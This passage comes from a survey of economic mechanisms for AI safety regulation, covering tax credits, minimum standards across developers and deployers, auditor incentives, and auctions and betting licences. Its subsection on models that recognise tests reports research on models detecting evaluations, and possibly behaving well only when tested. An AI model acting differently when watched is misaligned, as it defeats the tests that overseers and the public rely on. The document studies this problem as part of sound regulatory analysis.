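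Arbel proposes prizes partly because they may be harder to win with false claims. He cites a federal workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Companies with good safety records are probably the most likely to join, so the figure does not show how much of the difference is due to the recognition.

### Paying for speed

Even a credit that pays only for real safety research leaves the developer with more money, which it can spend on capabilities. Government contracts and discounts for customers would also increase its revenue, and faster clearances could bring its products into use sooner. Successful safety research could itself intensify the race, since developers in the earlier model of the takeoff period responded to better safety work by racing harder.

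Eyal-Cohen and Arbel see an advantage in tax incentives not slowing AI development, since they can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. This argument is persuasive if the main danger is neglect of safety research. If the danger comes from the pace of development, rewarding research does not address it, and a purchasing preference helps only if companies lose it when they move too fast.

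Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheaper compute if it commits to a certain level of safety. A developer that spent all the savings on speed would lose the discount, but officials would have to measure how safe its systems were rather than how much it had spent on them.

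## Minimum safety standards and who should bear them

A minimum safety standard applies before anything goes wrong, unlike liability, which a later section covers. Lawmakers who set one must decide which company has to meet it. A hospital's AI system, for example, may come from a developer that trained a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapted it for medicine, and either could have made it safer.

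Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak safety standard can make AI less safe than no standard would. Tsoy finds no such effect in his model of a supply chain. Neither paper uses data on real companies, so the disagreement comes from their assumptions.

### How a weak standard can backfire

The game in Laufer and colleagues has four steps:

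1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer builds a model, choosing its performance and its safety.
3. The specialist improves the model for its own field or abandons the project.
4. The two companies share the revenue in proportions they fixed in advance.

The specialist's floor applies to the finished product, so the developer's work counts towards it.

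The simplest version leaves out performance. Let x be the safety of the developer's model and y the safety of the finished product. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is also y, and each company gets half. An improvement costs its own square, which makes large improvements disproportionately expensive. The profits are

developer: y/2 − x²,

specialist: y/2 − (y − x)².

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety the developer has reached, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer stops at 0.25 for the same reason. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

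Suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone, slightly below the 0.50 the market already delivers. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist has to do all of it. That costs the specialist 0.240 and brings in 0.245, so it goes ahead. The developer spends nothing and makes a profit of 0.245, which is more than before, and safety falls to 0.49.

The developer could not have gained this way without the floor, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25 and the developer would have lost revenue on a worse product. The developer can count on the specialist to fill the gap only because the floor requires it.

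The paper gives the floor of 0.49 and the pair of floors at 0.5 and 1 as examples. The other rows follow from the same equations.

| Floor for developer | Floor for specialist | Safety of developer's model | Safety of finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
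| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

If a floor between 0.375 and 0.5 applies only to the specialist, safety falls to that floor. At 0.375, safety is a quarter lower than it would be with no rule. If the floor is below 0.375, letting safety fall to it would reduce revenue so much that the developer does better by carrying on as before. The range is narrower if the developer gets a smaller share of the revenue. With a fifth instead of half, it is 0.45 to 0.5.

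A safety floor of 1 that applies only to the specialist makes the product safer. But the developer then does just enough safety work to keep the specialist from giving up, which leaves the specialist with no profit.

The same minimum safety standard can be weak for one industry and strict for another. In an example with three kinds of specialist, Laufer and colleagues find that a minimum of 1.2 lowers safety in two of the three. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the developer prevents these reductions.

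The effect does not depend on these particular numbers. In the full version, the companies also choose performance. Laufer and colleagues prove that there is always some weak floor on the specialist that backfires if costs are quadratic and the market would produce some safety and some performance without a rule. The proof still holds if safety work makes performance more expensive, up to a limit. If the market would produce no safety at all, a floor cannot make things worse.

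Letting the companies renegotiate their shares once they know the floor doesn't solve the problem either. In the example with a floor of 0.49, the split that maximises their joint profit gives the developer 88% of the revenue, and safety still falls to 0.49. In simulations of nearly 50,000 games with three bargaining rules, floors also sometimes backfired under each rule.

### Why both companies may want a stricter rule

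With minimum safety standards of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles and both companies earn a third more than they would with no rule. They could have chosen these levels without a rule, but neither would have kept to them.

Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue, so both do too little. If they agreed to do more, the specialist would still earn most by adding only its usual 0.25 once the developer had done its part. The developer expects this, so it doesn't do its part either. A minimum standard for both lets each rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, and the earlier version of their paper suggests this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

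The last row of the table shows how far a regulator could go. Floors of 0.75 and 1.5 triple the product's safety and leave both companies exactly as well off as with no rule. Above 2, no division of the work is profitable, so nobody makes the product.

However, a weak floor for the specialist can still backfire if the developer's floor is too low. In this example, a developer floor of 0.25, the level the developer would choose anyway, is enough to prevent that, because the specialist always adds at least 0.25. A floor on the developer alone never backfires, but it can reduce the developer's profit while the specialist benefits, as in the fifth row.

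In this model, the companies gain from stricter rules only because customers pay for safety. If accidents mainly harmed people who weren't their customers, the companies' revenue would depend much less on safety, and a minimum standard would mostly be a cost to them.

### A supply chain in which weak standards do no harm

In Tsoy's model, the provider is the developer and the competing travel agencies are the specialists. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee for using its AI model. The agencies then do further safety training, and finally decide how much to sell.

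Safety comes from training data, and each additional data point reduces accidents by less than the one before. If the provider trains on n data points and an agency adds k of its own, the agency's chatbot is as safe as if the agency had trained it on

k + n^ρ

points of its own data. The number ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less useful for booking trips than the agency's own.

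Each data point costs an agency the same amount, so the agency adds data until the next point would cost more than the accident losses it would prevent. It therefore aims for the same total amount of data, however much the provider has already contributed.

The next table applies these formulas with invented figures, a ρ of 0.5 and a target of 100.

| Rule | Provider's data points | Worth to each agency | Agency's own data | Total |
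|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Agencies must reach 80 | 900 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Agencies must reach 120 | 900 | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Provider must use 2,500 | 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Provider must use 14,400 | 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

A minimum safety standard for the agencies changes nothing if it is below the level they already target, and raises safety if it is above it. A moderate minimum for the provider leaves the chatbots as safe as before but can reduce the total cost. For example, assume there are five agencies and one agency data point costs as much as 24 provider data points. The provider's extra 1,600 points in the fourth row then cost as much as about 67 agency points, and they save the agencies 100 points.

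The provider doesn't do this voluntarily because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. With a flat subscription fee, equal bargaining power and a ρ of 0.5, it uses a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. A usage-based fee makes the shortfall larger. As long as the agencies add to the provider's work, the shortfall raises their costs without making their chatbots less safe.

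The agencies err in the other direction. By Tsoy's formulas, if accidents fall in proportion to the data and the agencies' products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), two agencies aim for 15% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit, and five aim for 53% more.

Going from two agencies to five still lowers each agency's own safety target by 17%, because smaller profits leave less to protect, so this result does not mean that more competition makes AI safer. The level that maximises the industry's profit falls even faster. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes a similar effect on quality in general, where stronger price competition can reduce what companies spend on adapting a model. The level that is best for the industry is also not the level that is best for the public, and even Tsoy's main measure of market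 welfare leaves out direct harm to customers from accidents.

As in the other model, a minimum standard can be so strict that the agencies give up the AI system or the provider leaves the market.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Tsoy attributes the backfiring to the earlier paper's quadratic costs and its lack of a direct model of competition or bargaining. These three features do not seem equally important.

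How the developer is paid probably matters most. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the developer receives a share of revenue, so it loses nothing when the specialist has to spend more on safety. In Tsoy's model, the fee depends on what an agency gains from the AI system after paying for its own safety work, so a provider that left agencies with more of that work would have to accept a lower fee.

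This is enough to show that a weak floor cannot backfire. The provider's current choice already meets the floor, so the provider earns as much from it as before. Any choice that forced the agencies to do extra work would earn the provider less than it would have without the floor. The provider therefore still prefers its current choice.

The argument also holds when costs are quadratic. Suppose the same two companies agree that the developer receives half of what the specialist earns after paying for its safety work. Without a rule, the developer brings the product's safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.5, for a total of 0.75. If the regulator sets a floor of 0.7 for the specialist and the developer does nothing, the developer's profit falls from 0.188 to 0.105, so the weak floor no longer gives it a reason to do nothing.

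The form of the costs still matters if the companies share revenue. With quadratic costs, the specialist adds the same amount of safety work however much the developer does, so a developer that does less has a less safe product to sell. With Tsoy's constant cost per data point, specialists that do some safety work already make up for whatever the developer leaves undone, so a floor below their target gives the developer no new opportunity to leave work to them.

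Competition seems to matter least. Tsoy's result holds however different the agencies' products are, even if the agencies hardly compete. Competition affects how much safety the agencies want, but not whether a weak floor backfires. He also expects that adding rival providers would lower the fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. Laufer and colleagues leave the effect of competition open.

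### What data could settle it

Researchers could start with contracts. According to Qian and colleagues, developers typically charge specialists by the amount of data for adapting a model and by the volume of text for using it. If a developer charges everyone the same list price, a specialist's compliance costs will have little effect on what it pays the developer, which is closer to the revenue-sharing model. A minimum safety standard for specialists could even increase the developer's income from adaptation fees. A large customer that negotiates its own price is closer to Tsoy's case. Researchers could check whether negotiated fees fall when a new rule raises customers' costs.

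They could also study how specialists respond when a developer releases a safer model. If the specialists cut their own safety work by an equivalent amount, that would support Tsoy's cost assumption. If the specialists keep adding about as much as before, that would support Laufer and colleagues' assumption.

The most direct test would compare the safety of developers' models before and after a weak rule for specialists took effect. It would be hard to run because there are few frontier developers and they sell much the same models everywhere, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

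Both models also assume that adapting an AI model never makes it less safe. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge research showing that it can, especially when the developer has published the model's weights. A specialist could then undo some of the developer's safety work, which would be a reason to set a standard for the finished product even if the developer had already met one.

### Duties for the developer, the deployer or both

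A law looks like a poor choice in both models if it covers only deployers (the companies that put AI systems to use) and requires no more than they already do. In Laufer and colleagues' model, such a law may reduce safety, and in Tsoy's it changes nothing.

A lawmaker who doesn't know which model is closer to reality could combine a demanding standard for the finished product with one that requires the developer to maintain at least its current level of safety. In the first model, the developer's standard prevents the backfire. In the second, it adds no burden because the developer already meets it. The current level would be hard to determine, though, because a developer that expected such a rule would have a reason to understate its existing safety work.

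The European Union's AI Act places duties on both developers of general-purpose models and companies further down the chain. It is one of the laws that Laufer and colleagues cite for distinguishing between these actors. Dividing duties this way doesn't by itself prevent backfiring, because the developer's duty would also have to ensure a level of safety in the model. A duty to write documentation, for example, would still let the developer leave safety work to others.

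Tsoy's reassuring result does not extend to catastrophic risks, which his model excludes. A travel agency can keep its chatbot from giving bad legal advice, but it can't stop another of the developer's customers from using the underlying model to plan a biological attack. A safety standard for the agency would do little against that danger, so the developer would have to meet one itself.

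## Auctions and bets that screen out unsafe models

A minimum standard gives developers no reason to exceed it. Computer scientists have proposed an auction that rewards developers for exceeding the minimum and a system of bets that makes it unprofitable to submit an unsafe model.

### An auction for the safer model

In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024), developers submit their models to a regulator, which rejects any that score below a safety threshold and pairs the rest at random. Both developers in a pair may release their models, and the one with the safer model also receives a reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get back what they spent on safety.

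Safer models cost more in this scheme, so a developer chooses its score by choosing how much to spend. Let p be the minimum cost of reaching the threshold and v the value of the reward to a developer. Each developer knows its own v but knows only how values are distributed among its rivals. F(v) is the share of rivals that value the reward at v or less, and f(v) is the slope of F.

Suppose rivals follow a rule β under which they spend more the more they value the reward. A developer that spends β(x) beats every rival with a value below x, so its expected reward minus its spending is

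v·F(x) − β(x).

The rule is an equilibrium if each developer does best by choosing x = v, the amount meant for its own value. At that point, spending slightly more must add as much to the cost as to the expected reward, which means that β′(v) = v·f(v). A developer with no interest in the reward spends only p. Adding up the increases from there gives

β(v) = p + ∫₀ᵛ z·f(z) dz.

The integral is positive for any developer that values the reward and might face a rival that values it less. A developer that spends exactly p would lose to almost every rival, but by spending slightly more it would beat those that value the reward least.

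Take two developers, with invented figures in millions of dollars. Reaching the threshold costs 10, releasing the model is worth 40, and the reward is worth anything from 0 to 8 to each developer, with all values equally likely. The formula becomes β(v) = 10 + v²/16. A developer that values the reward at 4 should therefore spend 11. If its rival follows the formula, its choices compare as follows:

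| Spending on safety | Chance of winning the reward | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Model rejected | −9 |
| 10 | 0% | 30 |
| 11 | 50% | 31 |
| 12.25 | 75% | 30.75 |
| 14 | 100% | 30 |

On average, each developer spends 11.33, or 13% more than the threshold requires.

### What the simulations compared

Bornstein and colleagues report that their auction raises participants' spending on safety by up to about 20% and participation by up to 15%. Their abstract calls the increase in spending a gain in compliance. But they leave open how quickly safety improves with spending, so the 20% figure doesn't show how much safer the models would be.

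They computed both gains from their formulas, with developers' values drawn from two standard probability distributions. The baseline is their own version of a minimum standard, with the same threshold but no reward. Some of the gain in participation therefore comes from the reward itself, not from competition for it. A flat payment to every developer that passed would also increase participation, though it would not lead developers to exceed the threshold. A fairer comparison would have spent the same amount in both schemes.

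The percentage gain in spending also shrinks as the threshold gets more expensive. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives a gain of about 19% for a threshold that costs 0.25 and 12% for one that costs 0.5. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes that every developer whose release and reward are together worth more than the threshold costs will take part. At a cost of 0.5, about a fifth of those developers would expect to lose money and would stay out.

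In a separate simulation of 100,000 auctions between two developers, a developer that spent up to 50% more or less than the formula's amount always did worse. This checks the algebra, but it is weak evidence of how companies would bid because the simulated developers were following the formula.

The only experiment with actual AI models tested the assumption that safer models cost more to build. Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs of faces and raised the minority group's share of the data from 5% to 50%. A measure of unfairness between groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38. Collecting the additional minority-group data costs money, so the result supports the assumption for one kind of fairness in a small system.

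### Betting on one's own model

The auction assumes that the regulator can measure each model's safety exactly. Developers have private information only about how much they value release and the reward. The scheme of Singh and colleagues, described in the first section, instead deals with a provider that knows more about its model's safety than the regulator can learn from a limited test.

An ordinary pass-or-fail test can make it profitable for a provider to enter an unsafe model. Suppose entry costs $10 million, a licence is worth $250 million, and the test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models. The provider of an unsafe model can expect to gain 0.05 × $250 million = $12.5 million, which is more than the fee, so it enters. A test strict enough to prevent this may also fail many safe models. In a small simulation by Singh and colleagues, where the fee was 15% of the licence's value, the strictest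 tests passed so few safe models that their providers stayed out too.

Stephen Bates and co-authors studied this problem using the example of a drug regulator. In their scheme, described in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026), a company pays to enter, runs a trial, and receives a reward that depends on the results under terms agreed beforehand. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that the usual pass-or-fail procedure is not incentive-compatible, and instead describes a licence that grows with the strength of the evidence.

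Singh and colleagues use bets to build such a licence for AI. Suppose a model has to handle more than 90% of dangerous requests safely. The provider pays $10 million, which becomes its opening balance. Each time the model handles a test case safely, the balance grows by 5%, and each time it fails, the balance shrinks by 45%. After 100 cases, the provider may earn whatever is left from its model, up to $250 million. These figures are invented, but they follow the paper's formula:

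| Cases the model handles safely | Average change in balance per case | Expected licence (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | −2.5% | $0.8 |
| 90% | 0% | $9.7 |
| 95% | +2.5% | $89 |
| 98% | +4% | $215 |

At exactly 90%, the gains and losses cancel out, except that the cap makes the licence's expected value slightly lower than the fee. The provider may choose smaller bets, but these shrink gains and losses proportionally, so the break-even rate remains 90%. A provider whose model handles 85% of cases safely expects to lose almost its entire fee. It may get lucky, but unlike with the pass-or-fail test, the chance of that isn't worth the fee. An overconfident provider would enter by mistake, but would probably end up with a licence worth very little.

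### Which rules a bet can enforce

Regulators cannot enforce every safety rule this way, however they design the licences. Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme can attract every compliant provider and no others if and only if the non-compliant patterns of test results form a credal set. That requires any random mixture of non-compliant patterns to be non-compliant too, along with any pattern that non-compliant ones can approach arbitrarily closely. The second condition mostly concerns models exactly on the boundary of compliance, but the first rules out some sensible regulations.

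A rule might require a model to handle more than 85% of dangerous requests safely in each of English and Spanish. Model A handles 99% safely in English and 75% in Spanish, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. But a provider that randomly assigns each request to A or B with equal probability handles 87% safely in each language on average, and passes.

No set of licences can attract this provider and keep out the other two. A licence's expected value for the mixture is the average of its expected values for A and B, so if neither A nor B can expect to recover the fee, the mixture can't either. Conversely, if the non-compliant patterns form a credal set, a line always separates them from any given compliant pattern, and the regulator can turn that line into a licence whose expected value exceeds the fee only for patterns on the compliant side.

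The regulator in this example could refuse the mixture as well, but it would then also turn away a single model that scored 87% in both languages, because the test results would look the same. It could instead require an average above 90% across the two languages, which none of these providers meets. That rule is enforceable, but it would admit a model that scores 99% in English and only 82% in Spanish.

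Checklists usually have this problem, because a provider that fails any item is non-compliant and mixing models can average out failures on different items. So do rules about the worst-served group of users, though regulators have good reasons to want both. Such mixing is less clearly cheating than Singh and colleagues suggest, since users of the mixture in the example do get 87% safe handling in each language. The mixing would matter more if each model had a flaw that an attacker could find by trying repeatedly.

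In the first of three experiments by Singh and colleagues, a simulated provider mixed three forbidden patterns equally. The provider won a profitable licence when the regulator compared it with each pattern separately, but not when the regulator also considered mixtures of them.

The second used a standard set of bird photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear over water, so a classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, a classifier trained to do well on the rare combinations of bird and background reached the cap, while an ordinary one never recovered its fee. But the regulator had defined non-compliance as behaving like the ordinary classifier, or like a mixture of it and random guessing. An equally bad classifier that behaved differently could have counted as compliant.

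The third simulated a limit of 0.6 on the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The bets used a substitute measure that overstates the gap. Unfair providers stayed out, but so did fair ones with gaps between about 0.45 and 0.6.

### A score, a rival and a reward

Both schemes need a safety score. Bornstein and colleagues point to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which experts grade companies, as proof that a regulator could produce one. Such grades might separate careful companies from careless ones, but the auction also needs a score precise enough to show which of two similar models is safer. The more the score depends on chance, the less a developer gains by spending on safety beyond the threshold. Combining several dangers into one number also lets a developer work on whichever danger is cheapest to reduce.

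Rare disasters are especially hard to test for. If a rule allowed one catastrophic failure per million uses, even a provider making the largest permitted bets would need about 700,000 flawless test cases to double its balance.

The auction also needs developers to compete. If only one model passes, its developer has nobody to beat. Two developers could also agree to spend the minimum and let a coin toss decide who gets the reward. In the earlier example, the developer that values the reward at 4 would then expect a profit of 32 instead of 31. Either could break the agreement by spending slightly more, but the same few frontier developers would meet in every auction and could retaliate. Bornstein and colleagues show that their bidding formula carries over to repeated auctions, but they leave out this kind of cooperation.

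The reward has to be large, since no developer will spend more to win it than it is worth. Bornstein and colleagues mention tax credits of $10,000, and a Google model whose release is worth $3 billion. In their simulations, the reward averages a quarter of a developer's total possible gain from release and reward combined. For the Google model, that would be $1 billion. Faster approval might be worth that much to a developer, but it would leave less time to check the model.

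The bets cost the government less because providers pay to enter. The bets work only if the regulator can keep providers without a licence out of the market and hold the others to their earnings caps. A company that publishes its model's weights or sells from abroad may escape both the licence requirement and the cap. Singh and colleagues also warn that entry costs could favour large, established companies.

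### Models that recognise tests

Neither scheme works if models behave well only when someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. These figures don't measure how often models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

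Models sometimes bring up, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was taking during a web-research test, and that Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

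The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying it suspected a test. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in situations designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on reasoning models with public weights, where adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the models' answers. These experiments can't settle the question, because models may recognise a test without mentioning it.

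Even a modest gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use could defeat the bets. Suppose a model handles 98% of dangerous requests safely in tests but only 85% in use. Its provider still expects a licence worth $215 million, the same as if the model were safe. The provider's private knowledge doesn't help screen out the model, because the bet pays for test results, which the provider expects to be good. In an auction, a developer might even find it cheaper to improve its score by training on test-like examples than by making the model safer.

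A regulator could reduce the problem by continuing the bets after release, using samples of real conversations. Singh and colleagues' licences can gain or lose value as evidence arrives, so the licence of a model that behaved worse in use would gradually lose value. This could work for frequent, minor failures such as bad legal advice, but if a model helped someone build a biological weapon, its licence would lose value only after the harm was done.

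## Licensed private regulators and auditors

Someone has to run the tests that a safety rule depends on and keep improving them as models change. A government agency may not have the engineers to do this, and a developer that tests itself has a reason to be lenient. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that private companies regulate AI for a fee under a government licence. Several American legislatures have since taken up versions of the idea, though most differ from the original in important ways.

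### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield first described the scheme in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2, in a preprint called *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. They developed it further in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which a law journal published in 2026. A regulatory market works as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars.
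2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Companies that build or use AI must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they may choose which one and may switch.
4. The government audits the regulators, and any that stops achieving the outcome can lose its licence.

The outcome can be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank approves, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring methods that unjustifiably disadvantage a protected group. The private regulator works out how to achieve the outcome. A regulator that specialised in banks might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI systems handled them.

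Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets to solve two problems. The first is that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn their goals into technical requirements, so most governments have left the details to standard-setting bodies dominated by industry. The second is that many of those details involve value judgments, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation, and voters cannot hold an industry committee to account for them. In a regulatory market, elected governments make the value judgments and private regulators compete to find the cheapest way of putting them into practice. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, which might give companies more consistent rules without a treaty.

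The scheme depends on the government being able to tell whether a regulator is achieving the outcome. This is feasible for fraud or car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but much harder for catastrophes. Suppose a good regulator keeps each client's risk of a disaster at 1% a year, a bad one lets it rise to 5%, and each has three clients. After five years, the good regulator has an 86% chance of a clean record and the bad one has a 46% chance. A government that waited for results would renew the licences of many bad regulators, so it would have to judge their methods instead, which requires some of the expertise it was trying to hire.

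### Why paying for violations fails

Good auditing is expensive, and a private regulator may earn more by doing it badly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how a government could use extra payments to change this. The published version (Bova et al., 2024) calls the private regulators auditors. Both versions add these regulators to the evolutionary race described earlier, in which unsafe companies work faster but risk a setback.

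Auditors in the model are either thorough or careless. In the main example, a thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a careless one never does. A company that is caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies can see whether their auditor is thorough before they decide how safe to be, but the government can't see which auditors are thorough.

The next table shows what a company earns if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and carries a 60% risk of a setback. As in the earlier tables for this race, earnings are scaled so that each company earns 1 when both are safe, and they exclude the small cost of precautions.

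| Auditor | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 1 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Thorough | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

(The printed formula for an unsafe company with a safe rival omits the speed advantage. These figures restore it, in line with the original race model.)

A careless auditor leaves the payoffs of the original race unchanged, so companies still gain more from unsafe work, whereas with a thorough auditor a company does better by being safe whatever its rival does. Companies therefore learn to adjust their behaviour to their auditor.

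The government might offer auditors a reward for each unsafe company they catch, so that it pays only for results. The 2023 version calls this a bounty incentive and the later one an adversarial incentive. The problem is that a thorough auditor deters its clients from unsafe work and then has nobody to catch. It has paid for better tools but earns no bounties, so it does worse than a careless auditor and eventually gives up the tools. When the companies notice, they go back to unsafe work.

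Let r be the profit an auditor makes without any incentive, with r = 0 for a careless auditor and r = −1 for a thorough one. Let g be the payment and p the chance that a careless auditor catches an unsafe company. If companies are safe only under a thorough auditor, the bounty makes thoroughness worthwhile if

−1 > 0 + g·p,

which is impossible. Increasing the bounty does not help, and if careless auditors catch anyone at all, it makes carelessness more attractive. In the simulations, no auditor invested in better tools, and companies behaved as if there were no auditors.

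This result depends on companies knowing how good their auditor is. If they had to guess, some would guess wrong and get caught, and a large enough bounty could keep some auditors thorough. In the main example, the bounty would have to be above 1.67, because a thorough auditor earns only 60% of it on average even when every company is unsafe.

Bounties could also corrupt honest auditors. An auditor whose clients were all behaving well could earn a bounty only by exaggerating or inventing a violation. Bova et al. do not think this counts against the bug bounties that many technology companies pay outsiders for finding flaws in their software. The company offers those bounties itself and generally faces no punishment for the flaws, so it has little reason to hide them.

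### Vigilant incentives

The alternative is to pay every auditor g in advance and take the money back if the government discovers that the auditor missed a violation. Bova et al. call this a vigilant incentive. An auditor that deters all its clients from unsafe work keeps the payment, so it gets paid for preventing violations as well as finding them.

If companies are safe only under a thorough auditor, being thorough pays if

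g − 1 > g·p², which simplifies to g > 1/(1 − p²).

Each auditor watches two competing companies and keeps the payment, g, only if it catches both, so the chance of detection is squared. If careless auditors catch no unsafe companies, g must exceed 1, the difference in profit between careless and thorough work. If they catch half, g must exceed 1.33.

With g at 1.2, careless auditors catching nobody and thorough ones catching 60%, auditors earn the following:

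| How the companies behave | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant, thorough auditor | Vigilant, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Under the vigilant incentive, auditors profit from being thorough only in the last row, which is also the only row where the quality of the audit changes what companies do. A weakness remains in the first row, where companies are safe whatever the auditor does, so a careless auditor never misses anything and earns 1.20 for doing no work. In the simulations, auditors sometimes became complacent like this and unsafe companies returned, so vigilant incentives reduced unsafe work but did not eliminate it.

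The formula also assumes that the government always finds out when an auditor has missed something. If it finds out only with probability d, a careless auditor that catches nobody expects to keep g(1 − d), and thoroughness pays if

g − 1 > g(1 − d), which simplifies to g > 1/d.

A government would have to pay more than 2 if it discovers half of the missed violations, and more than 10 if it discovers a tenth. So even with private auditors, the government still has to monitor AI itself. Bova et al. agree that the scheme needs a government that knows a lot about the latest AI systems and can investigate companies independently.

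Auditors would also have to accept the terms, and a business that could lose its income over one missed flaw might struggle to attract investors. The model largely leaves out this problem. It also assumes 50 AI companies. The incentives became less effective when Bova et al. reduced the number to 10, and there are fewer than 10 frontier developers.

### When thorough auditing does harm

Bova et al. argue that, in their model, private auditors have an advantage over a government inspectorate because they guard against overregulation. An inspectorate that catches 60% of unsafe companies deters unsafe work wherever regulation would help, and does so more reliably than private auditors. But it also slows companies down in cases where all of them would earn more by taking the risk. Private auditors stop investing in those cases because they cannot deter the companies and so expect to lose the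 payment.

The usefulness of the comparison with an inspectorate depends on what counts as overregulation. Bova et al. give an illustrative example in which language models carry a 50% risk of disaster and neglecting safety makes development four times as fast. In their model, auditing would then mostly do harm, because two unsafe companies would each earn twice as much as two safe ones. Few people would accept a 50% risk of disaster for that reason. Like the original race model, the basic version counts only what the companies earn. When Bova et al. add harm to everyone else equal to a fifth of the benefit of getting AI sooner, auditing does considerably better, and they say that overregulation stops being a major concern once such harms are large enough. A government worried about catastrophes should therefore give the comparison little weight.

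### An opt-in version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version of Hadfield and Clark's scheme. A developer could choose to be certified by a licensed private body, which would publish safety and security standards and audit the developer once a year. In return, if a customer misused the developer's models, nobody could sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. Dean Ball wrote the paper while he was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has campaigned for the idea.

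The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if one escaped during testing and defrauded people. Ball also suggests weaker versions. The protection could end above a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million, or a certificate could create only a presumption that the developer had been careful, which a victim could try to disprove in court.

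Because joining is voluntary, developers will join only if they expect to be at least as well off as they would be outside the scheme. This participation constraint limits how much the scheme can demand. Suppose a developer expects to pay $12 million in damages for misuse unless it spends $8 million on safeguards that would prevent all of it. The threat of lawsuits alone leads it to spend the $8 million. If certification requires the same safeguards and adds $1 million in fees, the developer stays out. If certification costs only $3 million in total and prevents a quarter of the harm, the developer joins, drops its other safeguards and leaves victims with $9 million in losses. With these figures, the scheme attracts the developer only if it requires weaker safeguards than the threat of lawsuits would have produced.

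Ball would reply that lawsuits do not work this well. He argues that juries award very different sums for similar harms, and that victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. A developer may pay extra to avoid that uncertainty. It may also want a certificate to show banks, hospitals and other cautious customers. These benefits could persuade developers to accept a stricter standard than the one in the example. How much stricter depends on how well the courts would otherwise have handled misuse, which nobody knows yet.

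Ball's version also gives up part of what Hadfield and Clark wanted by letting the private bodies write the standards themselves. A government commission would license them mainly on technical ability and would have no broad power to make rules, although lawmakers could set targets later, once they had data on real harms. Until then, unelected organisations would decide how much risk is acceptable, which is close to the democratic problem that regulatory markets were supposed to solve.

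### From proposal to law

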